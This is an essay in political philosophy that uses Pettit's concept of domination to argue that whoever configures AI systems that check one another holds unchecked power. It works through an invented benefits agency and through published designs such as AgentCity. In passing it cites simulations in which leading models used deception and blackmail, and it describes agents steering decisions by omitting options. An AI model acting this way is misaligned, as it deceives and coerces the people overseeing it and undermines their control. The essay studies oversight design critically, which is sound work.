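# Domination by those who design and configure rival AI checks

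## Domination and the proposal that AI systems check one another

Some writers on artificial intelligence want AI systems to restrain one another, much as courts, legislatures and executives do under a constitution. One system would review what another does, report its faults or block its actions, and face the same scrutiny in return. The idea appeals to people who distrust any single very powerful machine and any single company or government that might own it.

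An objection to it comes from political philosophy. Somebody has to decide which AI checks which, what each one looks for, and what follows when it finds something. Whoever decides these things may hold a power over everyone else that nobody else can challenge. Republican political theorists have a word for being subject to such a power: domination. ("Republican" here has nothing to do with the American party. It names a line of thought that runs from Rome through Machiavelli and the English republicans of the seventeenth century to the American founders, and that the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit have turned into a modern research programme.)

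### What domination is

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) starts from a single choice in which a person can do X, Y or Z. Another agent interferes in that choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent can remove an option by force or by controlling an agenda. Penalizing an option counts as replacing it, because X with a fine attached is a different option from X. Misrepresentation includes lying about an option and subtler ways of manipulating how someone sees it.

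A person suffers domination when another agent has the power to interfere in their choice at will, or more or less at will, even if the agent never uses that power. Pettit's example is an employer who can fire staff for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time. The staff can speak freely only because the employer is willing to let them.

The traditional version of this case is the slave with a kindly master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that if freedom is the absence of interference, a slave whose master leaves him alone has a good deal of it, and a slave who learns to avoid the whip by reading his master's moods becomes freer each year. Most people find that hard to accept, because the slave's treatment still depends on those moods. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin pictured freedom as a set of open doors. Pettit, in *Republican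 Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), adds that there must also be no doorkeeper who could shut them.

"At will" means that nothing much checks the power. It doesn't accuse the holder, who may be decent and use the power well. Republicans disagree about what kind of check is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a procedural account, which requires effective rules, known to everyone concerned, that reliably control the power, from a democratic account, which requires the people subject to the power to control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Pettit takes the democratic side. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on a day's notice, however much she begs. Bob can frustrate her, but he doesn't dominate her, because he answers to her for how he does it.

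Not every dominated choice is a serious wrong, either. Pettit reserves that judgment for domination in the basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society: speaking, associating, moving house, owning and trading, changing jobs. He holds that everyone should be able to make these choices with equal and adequate security against other people's power to interfere. His measure of adequate security is the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look others in the eye and the others' power to interfere gives them no good reason for fear or deference. The test concerns people's reasons rather than their feelings, so a timid person with nothing to fear passes it, while a defiant slave fails. It does not require perfect protection. Social norms or the prospect of being shunned may be enough to keep the rich from using some of the powers that wealth gives them.

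Two further points in Pettit's account bear on companies and governments that run AI systems. First, collective bodies can dominate as well as individuals can. A local council does so if it has the power to discriminate against one quarter of the town, and so would a team of lifeguards with unlimited say over who may swim. But the mere possibility that strangers might one day combine against you is not domination, because no agent yet holds that power. Second, the dominating agent must know that it has the power, but the people under it need not. Someone who learns years later that they were at another's mercy was unfree at the time.

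### Private masters, public masters and contestation

Domination by private parties arises in relations that Pettit calls horizontal, such as those between spouses, employers and employees, or corporations and consumers. The remedy is mostly law. Criminal, contract and employment law deny the stronger side powers it would otherwise have, while other laws let the weaker side sue, strike or file for divorce. Welfare law is also a remedy, because people without money or skills may have to accept terms that leave them in someone else's power.

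But a state strong enough to do all this is strong enough to dominate everyone itself. This is the vertical problem, and it has occupied republicans for longer than the horizontal one. A state cannot avoid interfering, since it makes laws and enforces them. What republicans demand is that citizens share control, on equal terms, over how it does so. (Pettit has a separate measure for this, the tough-luck test.)

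An old answer to domination is to divide power. *The Federalist No. 51*, a February 1788 essay by James Madison or Alexander Hamilton defending the proposed US Constitution, makes the classic argument. It holds that external limits on the branches of government are inadequate, so the government's internal structure must let each branch keep the others in their proper places. Officials need both the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to use them: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Their pay must also be outside the other branches' control, since judges whose pay depends on the legislature are independent of it in name only.

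Pettit agrees that the rule of law probably needs centres of power that check one another, including at least an independent judiciary. Yet few republicans today think that dividing power this way is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a carefully drafted constitution will not cover every case, so courts and agencies keep some discretion, and legislatures keep a great deal. Three branches could check one another scrupulously and still ignore everyone outside them.

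Republicans therefore put weight on contestation, which means challenging a decision through courts, media, protest or some other channel that can force a review or a change. For this to work, officials must give reasons that outsiders can examine, the channels must be open to everybody, and some forum must be able to hear the complaint and act on it. Pettit writes in his 2024 chapter that checks and balances help to disarm the government, while contestation and elections arm the people against it. He adds that the people must be able to amend the framework itself, under safeguards that stop any one group from using an amendment to shut the others out.

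### The proposal

The idea of AI overseers is at least a decade old. Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, proposed "AI Guardians", a second layer of software that would monitor operational AI systems. A guardian in a self-driving car, for instance, would check whether the car had learned from the traffic around it that speeding is normal. Others would investigate drone crashes or audit the treatment advice that hospital systems give to doctors. The guardians would supervise from above, on the model of foremen and accountants. They did not have to be smarter than the systems under them, just as a household circuit breaker is much simpler than the wiring it protects.

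David Brin, a science-fiction writer who trained as a physicist, wants to control AI through rivalry instead of supervision. His 2023 WIRED essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, rejects three pictures of the AI future that he thinks dominate expert opinion: AI owned by a few giant institutions, AI as a shapeless thing that copies itself everywhere, and AI as one supreme machine. He likens them to feudalism, chaos and despotism. He argues that free societies restrained powerful people by making them compete in markets, courts, science and elections, and he would do the same with AI.

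That requires distinct competitors, so Brin would press the most capable AI systems to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength. Each would have a registered name and a "Soul Kernel", a piece of its identity stored in one particular computer, which customers and rivals could query to confirm whom they were dealing with. Nobody would do business with systems that refused. The individuals would then compete for rewards, above all for detecting and denouncing misconduct by their peers. The rewards might be memory, processing power or access to physical resources. In a blog post from the same summer, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) added that an AI that grew more capable while behaving well could reproduce by splitting into smaller successors, so that no competitor became too big for the contest.

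Brin hopes this would outlast human supervision. A reader asked ChatGPT to review his 2026 book on the subject, and in his notes in *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'*, Brin (2026) complained that the chatbot had missed the main point, which was how to give very intelligent systems a reason to hold one another accountable even after companies and governments have lost control of them.

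Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, model their proposal more closely on existing government. All three belong to a research team at Google, and Evans and Bratton also hold university posts. They expect advanced AI to develop as a society of many agents and people. They doubt that today's main training method, in which human ratings steer a model's behaviour, can scale to billions of agents, and they compare it to a parent correcting a child. They would rely on institutions, meaning roles with known rules. A courtroom works because everyone understands what a judge, an attorney and a jury do, whoever fills those roles.

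Applied to public life, this becomes a system of checks and balances. Governments would run AI systems designed around values such as transparency, equity and due process. These systems would check the AI systems of private firms and of other branches of government, "and vice versa". A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but falls harder on one protected group than on others. A judicial AI might examine whether an executive-branch AI's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. People would fill some of the roles alongside the machines. The proposal cites the Federalist essays to support its claim that "power must check power".

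Etzioni and Etzioni gave three reasons not to leave the checking to people. AI systems keep learning after release and can drift from their programmers' guidelines faster than any human could follow, they are opaque, sometimes even to the people who wrote them, and they make many decisions without asking anyone. Brin argues that only an AI will be quick enough to catch another AI lying or cheating, and that legislation moves much more slowly. In Reason (2024) he added that AI rivals might notice faults in one another that humans would miss. Evans and colleagues illustrate human checking with a scenario in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission sends business-school graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI-assisted trading platforms colluding in ways that no spreadsheet could show.

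This case is plausible, but it rests on analogy and illustration. The closest it comes to experimental evidence is a result Evans and colleagues report from their own earlier work. They found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like an internal debate as they work through a problem, and that strengthening this debate makes their answers more accurate. Because that result is about argument inside a single model, it does not show whether a regulator's AI would catch a company's AI when the company would rather it did not.

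### The objection in five steps

A *checker* is an AI system whose task is to review, report on or block what another AI system does. The *arrangement of checks* covers who checks whom, with what mandate, on what information and with what consequences, as well as how any of this may change. The *configurer* is the person or body that can set or change the arrangement.

1. AI systems can check one another only within some arrangement of checks.
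2. Some agent, the configurer, chooses the arrangement and can change it.
3. The arrangement largely decides whom the checks protect, and from what.
4. The people subject to the arrangement do not control the configurer's choice.
5. So the configurer dominates them.

Much of the support for the objection's opening steps comes from the proposal's own supporters. When a reader told Brin that competitive games need rules and referees, he agreed entirely and said that politics is how people settle on the rules. Three years later, Brin (2026) wrote in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* that "some entity has to create the regulations" without which any competitive system soon falls apart. He also wondered then whether AI systems might set up a light-handed supervisor of their own, so the configurer in his scheme need not be human. In his WIRED essay, he declined to say what due process for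 an accused AI would look like, but somebody would have to define it, and somebody would have to hand out the memory and processing power that reward a successful denunciation. Another commenter on the 2023 post, Michael C. Rush, raised almost exactly the same question as the objection when he asked who gets to set the standards and protocols.

Etzioni and Etzioni argue that the people who build and employ AI systems should have the ultimate authority over their "design, operation, and oversight", because those people will be held responsible for the systems. Courts and police would also bring in some AI guardians of their own. Evans and colleagues write that governments will need AI systems with "explicitly invested" values, but do not say who would choose those values. Sociologists following Tom Burns would call the configurer's power meta-power, meaning power over the rules within which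 others exercise theirs.

The claim about protection in step 3 is easiest to see in the hiring case. Suppose the labour department's AI is instructed to look for disparate impact by sex and by race. Its audit protects a woman whom the company's algorithm marks down, but not a man of sixty whom the algorithm marks down for his age. He is unprotected because whoever wrote the AI's instructions left out age, even though the AI does its job perfectly and nobody interferes with the audit.

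Step 4 concerns control over that mandate, not remedies for particular results. The older applicant may be able to appeal his rejection, and the company may have to reply, but he has no share in deciding what the auditor looks for and no way to force the department to reconsider. The step relies on the democratic account of unchecked power. A configurer bound by clear, published and reliable rules might satisfy the procedural account even if the applicants had no say.

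Under Pettit's definition, a configurer can dominate the public without being hostile or even careless. A company that drew up generous checks and never tampered with them would still dominate the public, as a kindly master dominates a slave, if it could alter the checks more or less as it pleased and people's basic liberties depended on the result. Changing jobs is one of those liberties, and Evans and colleagues also have sentencing and the allocation of benefits in mind. If the configurer is a company, the domination is private and the remedy would ordinarily be law. If it is a state, citizens again face the vertical problem of domination by the state. Another AI to watch the state would also need a configurer, which leads to the old regress of guardians.

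## What is decided when AI checks are set up

Step 1 of the objection, that AI systems can check one another only within some arrangement of checks, is close to true by definition. To check another system's output rather than merely read it, a system has to look for something, and its findings have to reach someone or block something. That is already a small arrangement, planned or not. Step 2, that someone chooses the arrangement, is easier to doubt. Whether anyone does depends on what there is to choose, which an invented case shows more clearly than a definition.

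### A benefits agency and its three checkers

Suppose a government agency pays disability and housing benefits. Every night an AI system goes through the claimants' files and proposes to stop some payments. Three other AI systems review each proposal. The facts checker tests whether the records behind it are right, the law checker tests whether the regulations allow the payment to stop, and the hardship checker assesses what would happen to the household without the money.

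A press release could leave it there. The people who build the arrangement have to settle all of the following before it can run.

| Decision | What the agency chooses |
|---|---|
| Who checks whom | All three checkers review proposals to stop payments. They do not review one another, or the instructions that officials give the proposing system. |
| Mandate | Facts: does the income data belong to this claimant? Law: does a regulation permit the stop? Hardship: would the household lose its home within thirty days? |
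| Information | The facts checker receives the file and the tax records, the law checker the regulations and the proposing system's summary, the hardship checker the rent and bank records. None of them hears from the claimant. |
| What follows from a finding | With one objection or none, the payment stops and any objection goes into a log. With two or three, the payment continues and a caseworker decides within ten days. |
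| Who builds, pays for and replaces the checkers | The company that built the proposing system supplies the facts and hardship checkers, and a second company the law checker. The agency pays both and can replace any checker at thirty days' notice. |
| Ties | A checker that lacks data abstains. If the other two then disagree, the payment stops. |
| Amendment | The agency's director can change any of this by internal memo, without notice. |

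The agency could have decided each of these points differently. It could have let a single objection hold up a payment, asked the claimant to comment first, or let someone else supply the checkers. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes combining three sources of audit for the AI systems of US agencies: units inside the agencies, outside watchdogs such as the Government Accountability Office and the inspectors general, and a central review of the most important systems, perhaps by the White House office that now reviews major regulations. In the invented agency, the checkers review the proposals of the body that pays them.

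The lines also interact, so a claimant can wrongly lose her payment even when every checker works as configured. Suppose her file contains the wages of a stranger with the same name. The facts checker finds the mistake and objects. The law checker doesn't object because it has only the proposing system's summary, which lists the wages as hers. The hardship checker doesn't object because it calculates that her landlord could not evict her within thirty days. A single objection is only logged, so her payment stops.

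Officials may make some of these choices without noticing. If nobody looks at the software vendor's default setting for abstentions, that setting becomes the agency's policy towards families with incomplete records. Step 2 requires someone who could have set each line differently and still can, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. Here that person is the director.

### Power over the rules

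The director's power to rewrite the table differs in kind from a caseworker's power to stop a payment. Burns, Hall and McGinty (2016), in *The Social Power Paradigm*, define meta-power as the ability to construct the rules, conditions and institutions within which other people pursue their aims. Someone can be powerful under a set of rules and still be unable to change them. On their account, meta-power can shape which actions are open to people, what people gain or lose by them, and how people understand what they are doing.

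The agency has counterparts to all of these. The director decides whether a checker can hold up a payment or only comment on it. Vendors who want their contracts renewed have a reason to supply checkers that produce some findings rather than others. The thirty-day definition of hardship determines how the hardship checker assesses every file.

In *Four Levels of Power* (2020), the Harvard political scientist Archon Fung distinguishes everyday, policy, structural and ethical power, using housing as one example. A lawyer who prevents one family's eviction uses everyday power, while a legislature that strengthens the rights of all tenants acts at the level of laws and policies. Structural power concerns the terms on which groups fight over such laws. For example, an activist might win funding and a formal role for tenant advocates in local government. Ethical power concerns public beliefs, such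 as whether people think of housing as a right. A caseworker has everyday power over a claimant, and the benefit regulations belong to the level of policy. Much of the director's table is structural, because it determines who or what will speak up for a claimant, and with what effect.

Agenda-setting is harder to distinguish from meta-power. The political theorist Steven Lukes treated it as a second dimension of power, beyond winning open conflicts, in which people in the right position can keep an issue from coming up for decision. An official who never puts complaints about the hardship checker on the review meeting's agenda has this power. Burns and colleagues argue that Lukes missed the further power to create or abolish the meeting itself. They report that Lukes told Burns he had considered including meta-power in the 2005 edition of his book but decided against it. The distinction is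 less clear than they suggest, since their own summary of Lukes's second dimension already includes procedural and organising rules. It still matters in practice, because colleagues can accuse the official of breaking the meeting's rules, while a director who is free to rewrite the rules first can avoid that charge.

Writing the values of a single model is also a separate job. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and train a model to criticise and revise its own output according to them. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, contrasts this with rules that bind many systems from different makers while they run, regardless of how each tends to behave. The agency could buy three checkers with good values and still give the law checker only the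 proposing system's summary to read.

Ghoroghi also borrows an argument from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who distinguished choosing rules from making decisions under them. They thought people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on rules, because nobody knows what position they will later be in. That may hold for some of the office buildings Ghoroghi studies. It fits the agency poorly, because officials and claimants already know which of them will run the payments and which will live on them.

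### The choice in published designs

Designers of systems in which AI agents restrain one another mostly accept that somebody has to choose how the checks are set up. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of agents with a "governance graph". Each agent has a standing, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. The graph sets which observed conduct moves an agent from one standing to another and what the agent may do in each. The simplest version has two standings and about three numbers to set, while a version with four standings has at least eighteen numbers to set. With *n* standings there are *n*² possible moves between them, each with its own trigger, penalty and conditions for return. Pierucci and colleagues write that no shape is canonical, and they leave finding a good one to an "institutional modeller".

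Proponents of governing AI agents through a single graph count it as progress because it takes less work to verify. Someone verifying *N* agents by inspection would also have to examine *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, in case two harmless agents did harm together. The modeller verifies one graph, however many agents it governs. But this takes less work because every agent is under the same graph, so whoever draws it up sets the terms for all of them at once.

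A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), applies the idea to AI agents that collude on prices. Its enforcement software can carry out only what a public manifest declares. This protects against improvised punishments but does not reduce the power of whoever writes the manifest. In *Democracy-in-Silico* (2025), which simulates societies of AI agents, the researchers use a settings file to pick one option on each of three dimensions before each run, such as whether the agents debate freely or through an AI mediator.

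*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) is unusual in giving job titles to those who configure the checks. AI agents propose actions, a rule-based engine decides on them, and another layer issues a permit for each act and settles conflicts between proposals. A Policy Engineer drafts the rules, an Intent Architect and a Policy Auditor both sign them, and the agents cannot edit them.

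Ghoroghi gives the fullest worked case. On a summer afternoon, an electricity grid's agent asks an office building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts for two hours. The building operator's agent offers to let the rooms warm up. A verifier, a physical model of the building, rejects this plan because the top floor could reach 28.5 degrees, allowing for error, and the fixed ceiling is 28. It accepts a second plan that cools the rooms in advance. An operator who thinks a refusal is wrong can appeal to an independent audit body staffed by people, and there is compensation if the verifier was at fault. The parties can relax the ordinary comfort band by logged consent, but to change the ceiling they need notice, the agreement of every class of party and a human signature. The ceiling protects occupants who take no part in the bargaining, and Ghoroghi calls it a political choice, not a physical constant.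 This procedure spreads the configurer's power widely compared with the agency director's memo, but someone still has to decide what the classes of party are and who speaks for each.

### AgentCity and its human principals

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI as a power in society alongside people, states and enterprises. It argues that as machines take over more analysis and decision-making, the distinctively human task becomes designing "the constitutional environment" in which they operate. AgentCity, a proposed economy of AI agents with a separation of powers, shows how much depends on which humans do the designing.

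In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) divide the work among three branches. Agents with different owners write the rules for each task as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Software carries out the rules, and humans judge. Each branch receives different information. The agents that write the rules get data on past performance but not on the inner workings of the software that executes them. The executing branch gets the terms of a contract but no record of the debate behind it. The human judges get the audit trail and the voting record, but cannot give orders to either of the other branches. Ruan and Zhang also set the voting rules. The agents rank all the proposals, the one that wins the most head-to-head comparisons passes, and a second voting rule breaks ties.

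The agents decide what work gets done, but human principals control how it is evaluated by setting what the design calls "constitutional parameters". These include how quickly an agent's reputation changes, how heavily quality is weighted relative to price when agents bid for work (0.6 to 0.4 by default), the minimum stake, the quorum, and the thresholds for freezing suspect work.

Human principals fall into two classes. Foundation principals put up the capital, define the economy's mandate and install its founding contracts. Agent owners supply agents and collateral. A panel of at least five adjudicators, and preferably seven, can amend the constitution, freeze operations and order sanctions. Its members may not have ties to participating agents, and removing a member from a panel of seven takes five votes. Each member posts a deposit to make bribery expensive. The recommended deposit is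 the value of the whole mission divided by the number of members.

These are sensible precautions against corruption, but they also show that AgentCity was designed with foundation principals and agent owners in mind. If it ran the benefits agency's checks, the agency would presumably be the foundation principal and the vendors would be agent owners. The claimants would be neither, and few of them could afford the deposit.

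The system comes with four "clerk" agents. A Registrar ties each agent to its owner, a Speaker runs the debates, a Regulator supplies performance evidence before each debate, and a Codifier turns the result into code. The clerks cannot vote, but whoever supplies the Regulator supplies the evidence on which everyone else deliberates, and the design assumes that all four clerks are trustworthy. Ruan and Zhang leave to later work both the election of clerks and the study of what a corrupted clerk could do. They do list as a threat a model supplier that could bias every agent built on its model at once. In that case, whoever writes the model's values would also largely control the checks.

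Ruan and Zhang describe the goal as collective alignment "without top-down rules". They are more accurate in their list of limitations, where they concede that the agents govern their tasks but not their institutions. The paper reports no results from its main experiments, which were still running. Those results would not settle the question of which humans adjudicate, because a fixed decision rule stands in for the human adjudicators. In a longer companion paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) sends disputes to a "Judicial DAO" (a decentralized autonomous organization, which runs through blockchain software) and puts the widest tier of the economy under another DAO. Ruan admits that more theory is needed on when the decisions of such bodies would command the assent of all participants, a group that does not include the claimants.

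### Who controls the options and the agents

An AI system can also hold power that nobody meant to give it. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), which deals with systems that advise on irreversible decisions, defines selection power as control over which options a system generates, which of them it shows, and how it frames them. Formally, it is a function that takes the system's internal state and its situation and returns a subset of the permitted options. The system can steer a decision by leaving options out, even if every option it returns satisfies every rule. The agency's proposing system could easily propose stopping a payment and never propose asking the claimant for a missing document. The checkers would not find out, because they review only the proposals they receive.

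The remedy in *Towards Selection as Power* stops the agent from generating and narrowing the options itself, adds randomness that the agent cannot predict, tests the reasons it gives, and halts the process openly when something fails. In adversarial tests on financial scenarios, the agent could no longer determine an outcome with certainty, though the selections still clustered to some degree. The tests assume that the agent knows the governing rules but cannot change them. The people who write the rules can change them, and they gain more of the agent's power over selection as the rules bind it more tightly.

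*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) examines the power of people who design and configure AI agents. Shariff, an independent researcher writing for companies, calls their position agent-design authority. Auditors, in Shariff's view, should ask who writes or approves an agent's objective, who limits what it may do, and who controls the records it consults to check whether it may act. Shariff borrows the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between the formal right to give an order and the likelihood that others will obey it. Human organisations always have a gap between the two, but Shariff argues that an AI agent has no ambitions of its own and is therefore "a perfect instrument" for whoever controls its settings. Shariff concludes that introducing such agents moves power around an organisation without removing it.

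A director may not have perfect control over the AI checkers. Pierucci and colleagues start from evidence that capable models can acquire goals their developers did not intend, including simulations in which leading models used deception and blackmail when these looked useful. A director might therefore ask for one kind of checker and get another. That would weaken the director's control over the results, but the director would still choose who checks whom.

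Shariff also observes that agent-design authority is often scattered among engineers, purchasing departments and vendors' default settings, which causes more trouble for step 2. In the agency, a vendor's engineer may have written the definition of hardship, a purchasing officer may have picked the vendor, and the IT department may control the records. None of them chose the arrangement. The agency still has a configurer, because the director can overrule them all, but an organisation with no such person might not. Shariff's audit method would help to find out whether it does, though nobody has yet tried the method. Shariff also recommends that a board committee, internal auditors or an outside assurance firm, rather than the technology chief, oversee this authority. That would restrain the technology chief but give no control to the people affected by the agents' decisions.

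### Could checks arise without anyone choosing them?

A believer in open competition may reject step 2. Nobody designed the English language or sets most market prices, and economists influenced by Friedrich Hayek call such results spontaneous orders. Checks among AI systems might develop the same way, as customers pay for systems that catch other systems' mistakes and drop those that don't. Burns and colleagues accept the general point, writing that many norms and cultural forms have no traceable designer and emerged organically, though still through visible human activity.

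Brin's contest among rival AI individuals is the fairest test, because it relies on competition more than the other proposals do. It would need someone to keep the registry of identities, and a keeper who can remove an AI from the registry can end its business and any scrutiny it was giving its rivals. It would also need entry rules that define what counts as one individual and when an individual has grown too strong for a fair contest, and someone to rule on disputed denunciations.

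Brin's defenders could answer that customers can do much of the enforcement themselves by refusing to deal with systems they distrust, so no central authority has to punish anyone. This is the most convincing part of the case for spontaneous checks. They could add that registries might compete too, but a registry is useful only if other people recognise it, so users will tend to settle on one or a few. The keeper of the leading registry will then have much of the power that competition was supposed to break up. A blockchain does not remove the problem. AgentCity runs on one, and it still has founding contracts, a Registrar and a panel that can amend the constitution. If ordinary courts hear the denunciations instead, the state configures that part of the scheme.

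Competition also serves the buyer, which for the three checkers is the agency. Claimants cannot take their disability benefit to another agency with better checkers, so vendors may compete fiercely to satisfy the agency rather than to protect claimants.

Some arrangements are unplanned. Ghoroghi describes AI agents arriving in buildings "vendor by vendor, one building at a time", with no common framework. One firm's heating controller might end up overriding another firm's comfort agent although nobody decided that it should. If the landlord could replace both systems but hasn't, the landlord is still a configurer. If no landlord, firm or regulator could change the pattern, there is no configurer, so step 2 fails and the objection does not apply to the pattern as a whole. The tenants may still be badly off, and each firm may dominate them within its own small domain. The objection would begin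 to apply to the whole pattern once someone could change it, which a framework like Ghoroghi's would make possible.

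## How the set-up can settle what the checks find

Step 3 of the objection is that the arrangement of checks largely decides whom they protect, and from what. A sceptic could accept that every arrangement has gaps but reply that good checkers will catch most mistakes however the director of the benefits agency organises them. The calculations below test that reply by keeping the checkers' abilities the same and changing only the director's settings: how many objections it takes to hold up a proposal to stop someone's payments, what a checker can read, and the order in which the checkers vote.

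### How many objections it takes

Suppose each of the three checkers objects to 80% of wrongful stops and overlooks the other 20%. Suppose their mistakes are independent, so that an oversight by one doesn't change the chance of an oversight by another. If a single objection can hold up a stop, a wrongful stop gets through only when all three checkers overlook it. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

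Under the agency's rule, which requires two objections, a wrongful stop also gets through when exactly one checker objects. This can happen in three ways, each with a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, which adds 9.6 percentage points and brings the miss rate to 10.4%. If all three checkers had to object, they would hold up a wrongful stop only 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and miss the other 48.8%. Out of 1,000 households facing a wrongful stop, 8, 104 or 488 would lose their money, depending on whether the director's table requires one, two or three objections.

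Protecting claimants this way has a drawback, because checkers also object to some justified stops. The last column below is based on each checker objecting to 10% of justified stops, again independently.

| Objections needed | Wrongful stops missed, independent errors | Wrongful stops missed, identical errors | Justified stops held up, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8% | 20% | 27.1% |
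| Two | 10.4% | 20% | 2.8% |
| Three | 48.8% | 20% | 0.1% |

A director who lets one objection hold up a stop will delay more than a quarter of the justified stops and overload the caseworkers with reviews. Requiring two objections is defensible, but it shifts the burden of error from the agency's budget to its claimants, who had no part in the choice.

Better checkers would also help. If each caught 95% of wrongful stops, the two-objection rule would miss only about 0.7% of them. So requiring one objection instead of two helps claimants roughly as much as cutting every checker's miss rate from 20% to 5%, and it can be done by memo, without any engineering work.

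The third column shows what happens if the checkers always make the same mistakes. The agency then pays for three checkers that perform no better than one, and the number of objections makes no difference.

Separate mandates cause a different problem, as with the claimant whose file contained a stranger's wages. When an error shows up only in the records that the facts checker reads, a one-objection rule would miss it 20% of the time. The agency's two-objection rule misses it every time, even if the facts checker never fails.

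### What a checker gets to read

The director can also influence what a checker believes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard result, using the example of a prosecutor facing a judge. The judge initially believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions and chooses the investigation: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask the expert witness. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result honestly, and the judge knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation. The judge still convicts 60% of the defendants.

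The agency is a close parallel because its law checker reads only a summary of each case. Suppose that checker alone decides, and approves a stop if it is at least 50% likely to be justified. Of 1,000 proposed stops, 300 are justified and 700 are wrongful. With no summary, the checker would give every stop a 30% chance of being justified and refuse them all. With a complete and accurate file, it would approve the 300 justified ones.

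Now suppose the director wants more stops approved and has the summary report only whether payroll records show wages under the claimant's name. The records show wages in all 300 justified cases. Because of namesakes and out-of-date entries, they also show wages in 300 of the 700 wrongful ones. If the summary reports no wages, the checker can be certain that the stop is wrongful, and it refuses. If the summary reports wages, the chance that the stop is justified is 300 in 600, exactly the 50% that the checker requires, and it approves. It approves 600 stops in total, half of them wrongful, although every summary is true and the checker draws the correct conclusion from each.

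No honest report could get the director more approvals. Evidence can raise a rational checker's estimate in some cases only if it lowers it in others, because the average must stay at 30%. If the checker approves a share *a* of the stops, with an estimate of at least 50% each time, those cases contribute at least 0.5*a* to the average. So 0.5*a* cannot exceed 0.3, and *a* cannot exceed 60%. In general, the ceiling is the starting estimate divided by the threshold. A checker that required 90% certainty would approve at most a third of the stops, and only about a tenth of those would be wrongful. But the director also sets the checker's mandate, which includes the threshold.

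Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a designer can gain in this way if the person deciding would not already do what the designer wants and a slight change in belief would not alter the decision. A yes-or-no checker with a fixed threshold nearly always meets the second condition. If the agency instead cut each payment in proportion to the checker's confidence that a stop was justified, no summary could raise the average cut, because the average confidence would stay at 30%.

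Giving the checker its own sources can protect claimants, but a weak source may achieve nothing against a director who expects it. If the checker could ask each claimant and learn the truth, it would approve only the 300 justified stops, whatever the summary reported. Suppose instead that claimants' replies expose a fifth of the wrongful stops. The director can loosen the summary's test so that 375 wrongful cases pass it instead of 300. The replies expose 75 of these, but the checker cannot tell the other 300 from the justified cases, so it approves 600 stops as before. On these numbers, the replies reduce the total only if they expose more than four-sevenths of the wrongful stops. Even a perfect source protects claimants only as long as the director cannot cut it off, and in the agency none of the checkers hears from claimants.

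The director also needs to know what share of the stops were justified. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who, unlike the judge, does not know how many defendants are guilty. A director who overestimates the share could lose every approval. If only 250 of the 1,000 stops were justified, and the same share of wrongful cases passed the payroll test as before, about 321 wrongful cases would pass alongside the 250. A checker that knew the true figures would give each of these stops a 44% chance of being justified and refuse every stop. A careful director would leave a margin for error and accept fewer approvals.

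### Which vote comes first

Sometimes the checkers can choose among more than two outcomes. Suppose the director lets them stop a payment, continue it, or suspend it while the claimant sends in documents. The facts checker gives priority to getting the documents. The law checker finds grounds in the regulations for stopping and for continuing, but hardly any for suspending. The hardship checker favors continuing the payment.

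| Checker | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Suspend | Stop | Continue |
| Law | Stop | Continue | Suspend |
| Hardship | Continue | Suspend | Stop |

When the checkers vote on two outcomes at a time, stopping beats continuing, continuing beats suspending, and suspending beats stopping, each by two to one. The majority's preferences run in a circle, so somebody has to decide which pair the checkers vote on first. If they begin with continuing against suspending, continuing wins and then loses to stopping. If they begin with stopping against continuing, stopping wins and then loses to suspending. Whichever outcome the director holds back for the second vote wins, so the director can get any of the three without changing anyone's preferences.

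Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, came to this problem through their flying club, which had to choose a fleet of aircraft. Earlier meetings had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members held strong, conflicting opinions and were to decide by majority vote in a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They then studied agendas experimentally and concluded that "within a range of circumstances" it seems possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone. They did not yet know how wide that range was or exactly why the influence worked.

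Whoever sets the agenda can influence the result before the first vote. Levine and Plott (1977) observe in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* that groups often narrow their options before they choose, and that a chairman may do the narrowing. In the agency, if the director never offered the option of suspending a payment, the votes would not go in a circle, and stopping would beat continuing every time.

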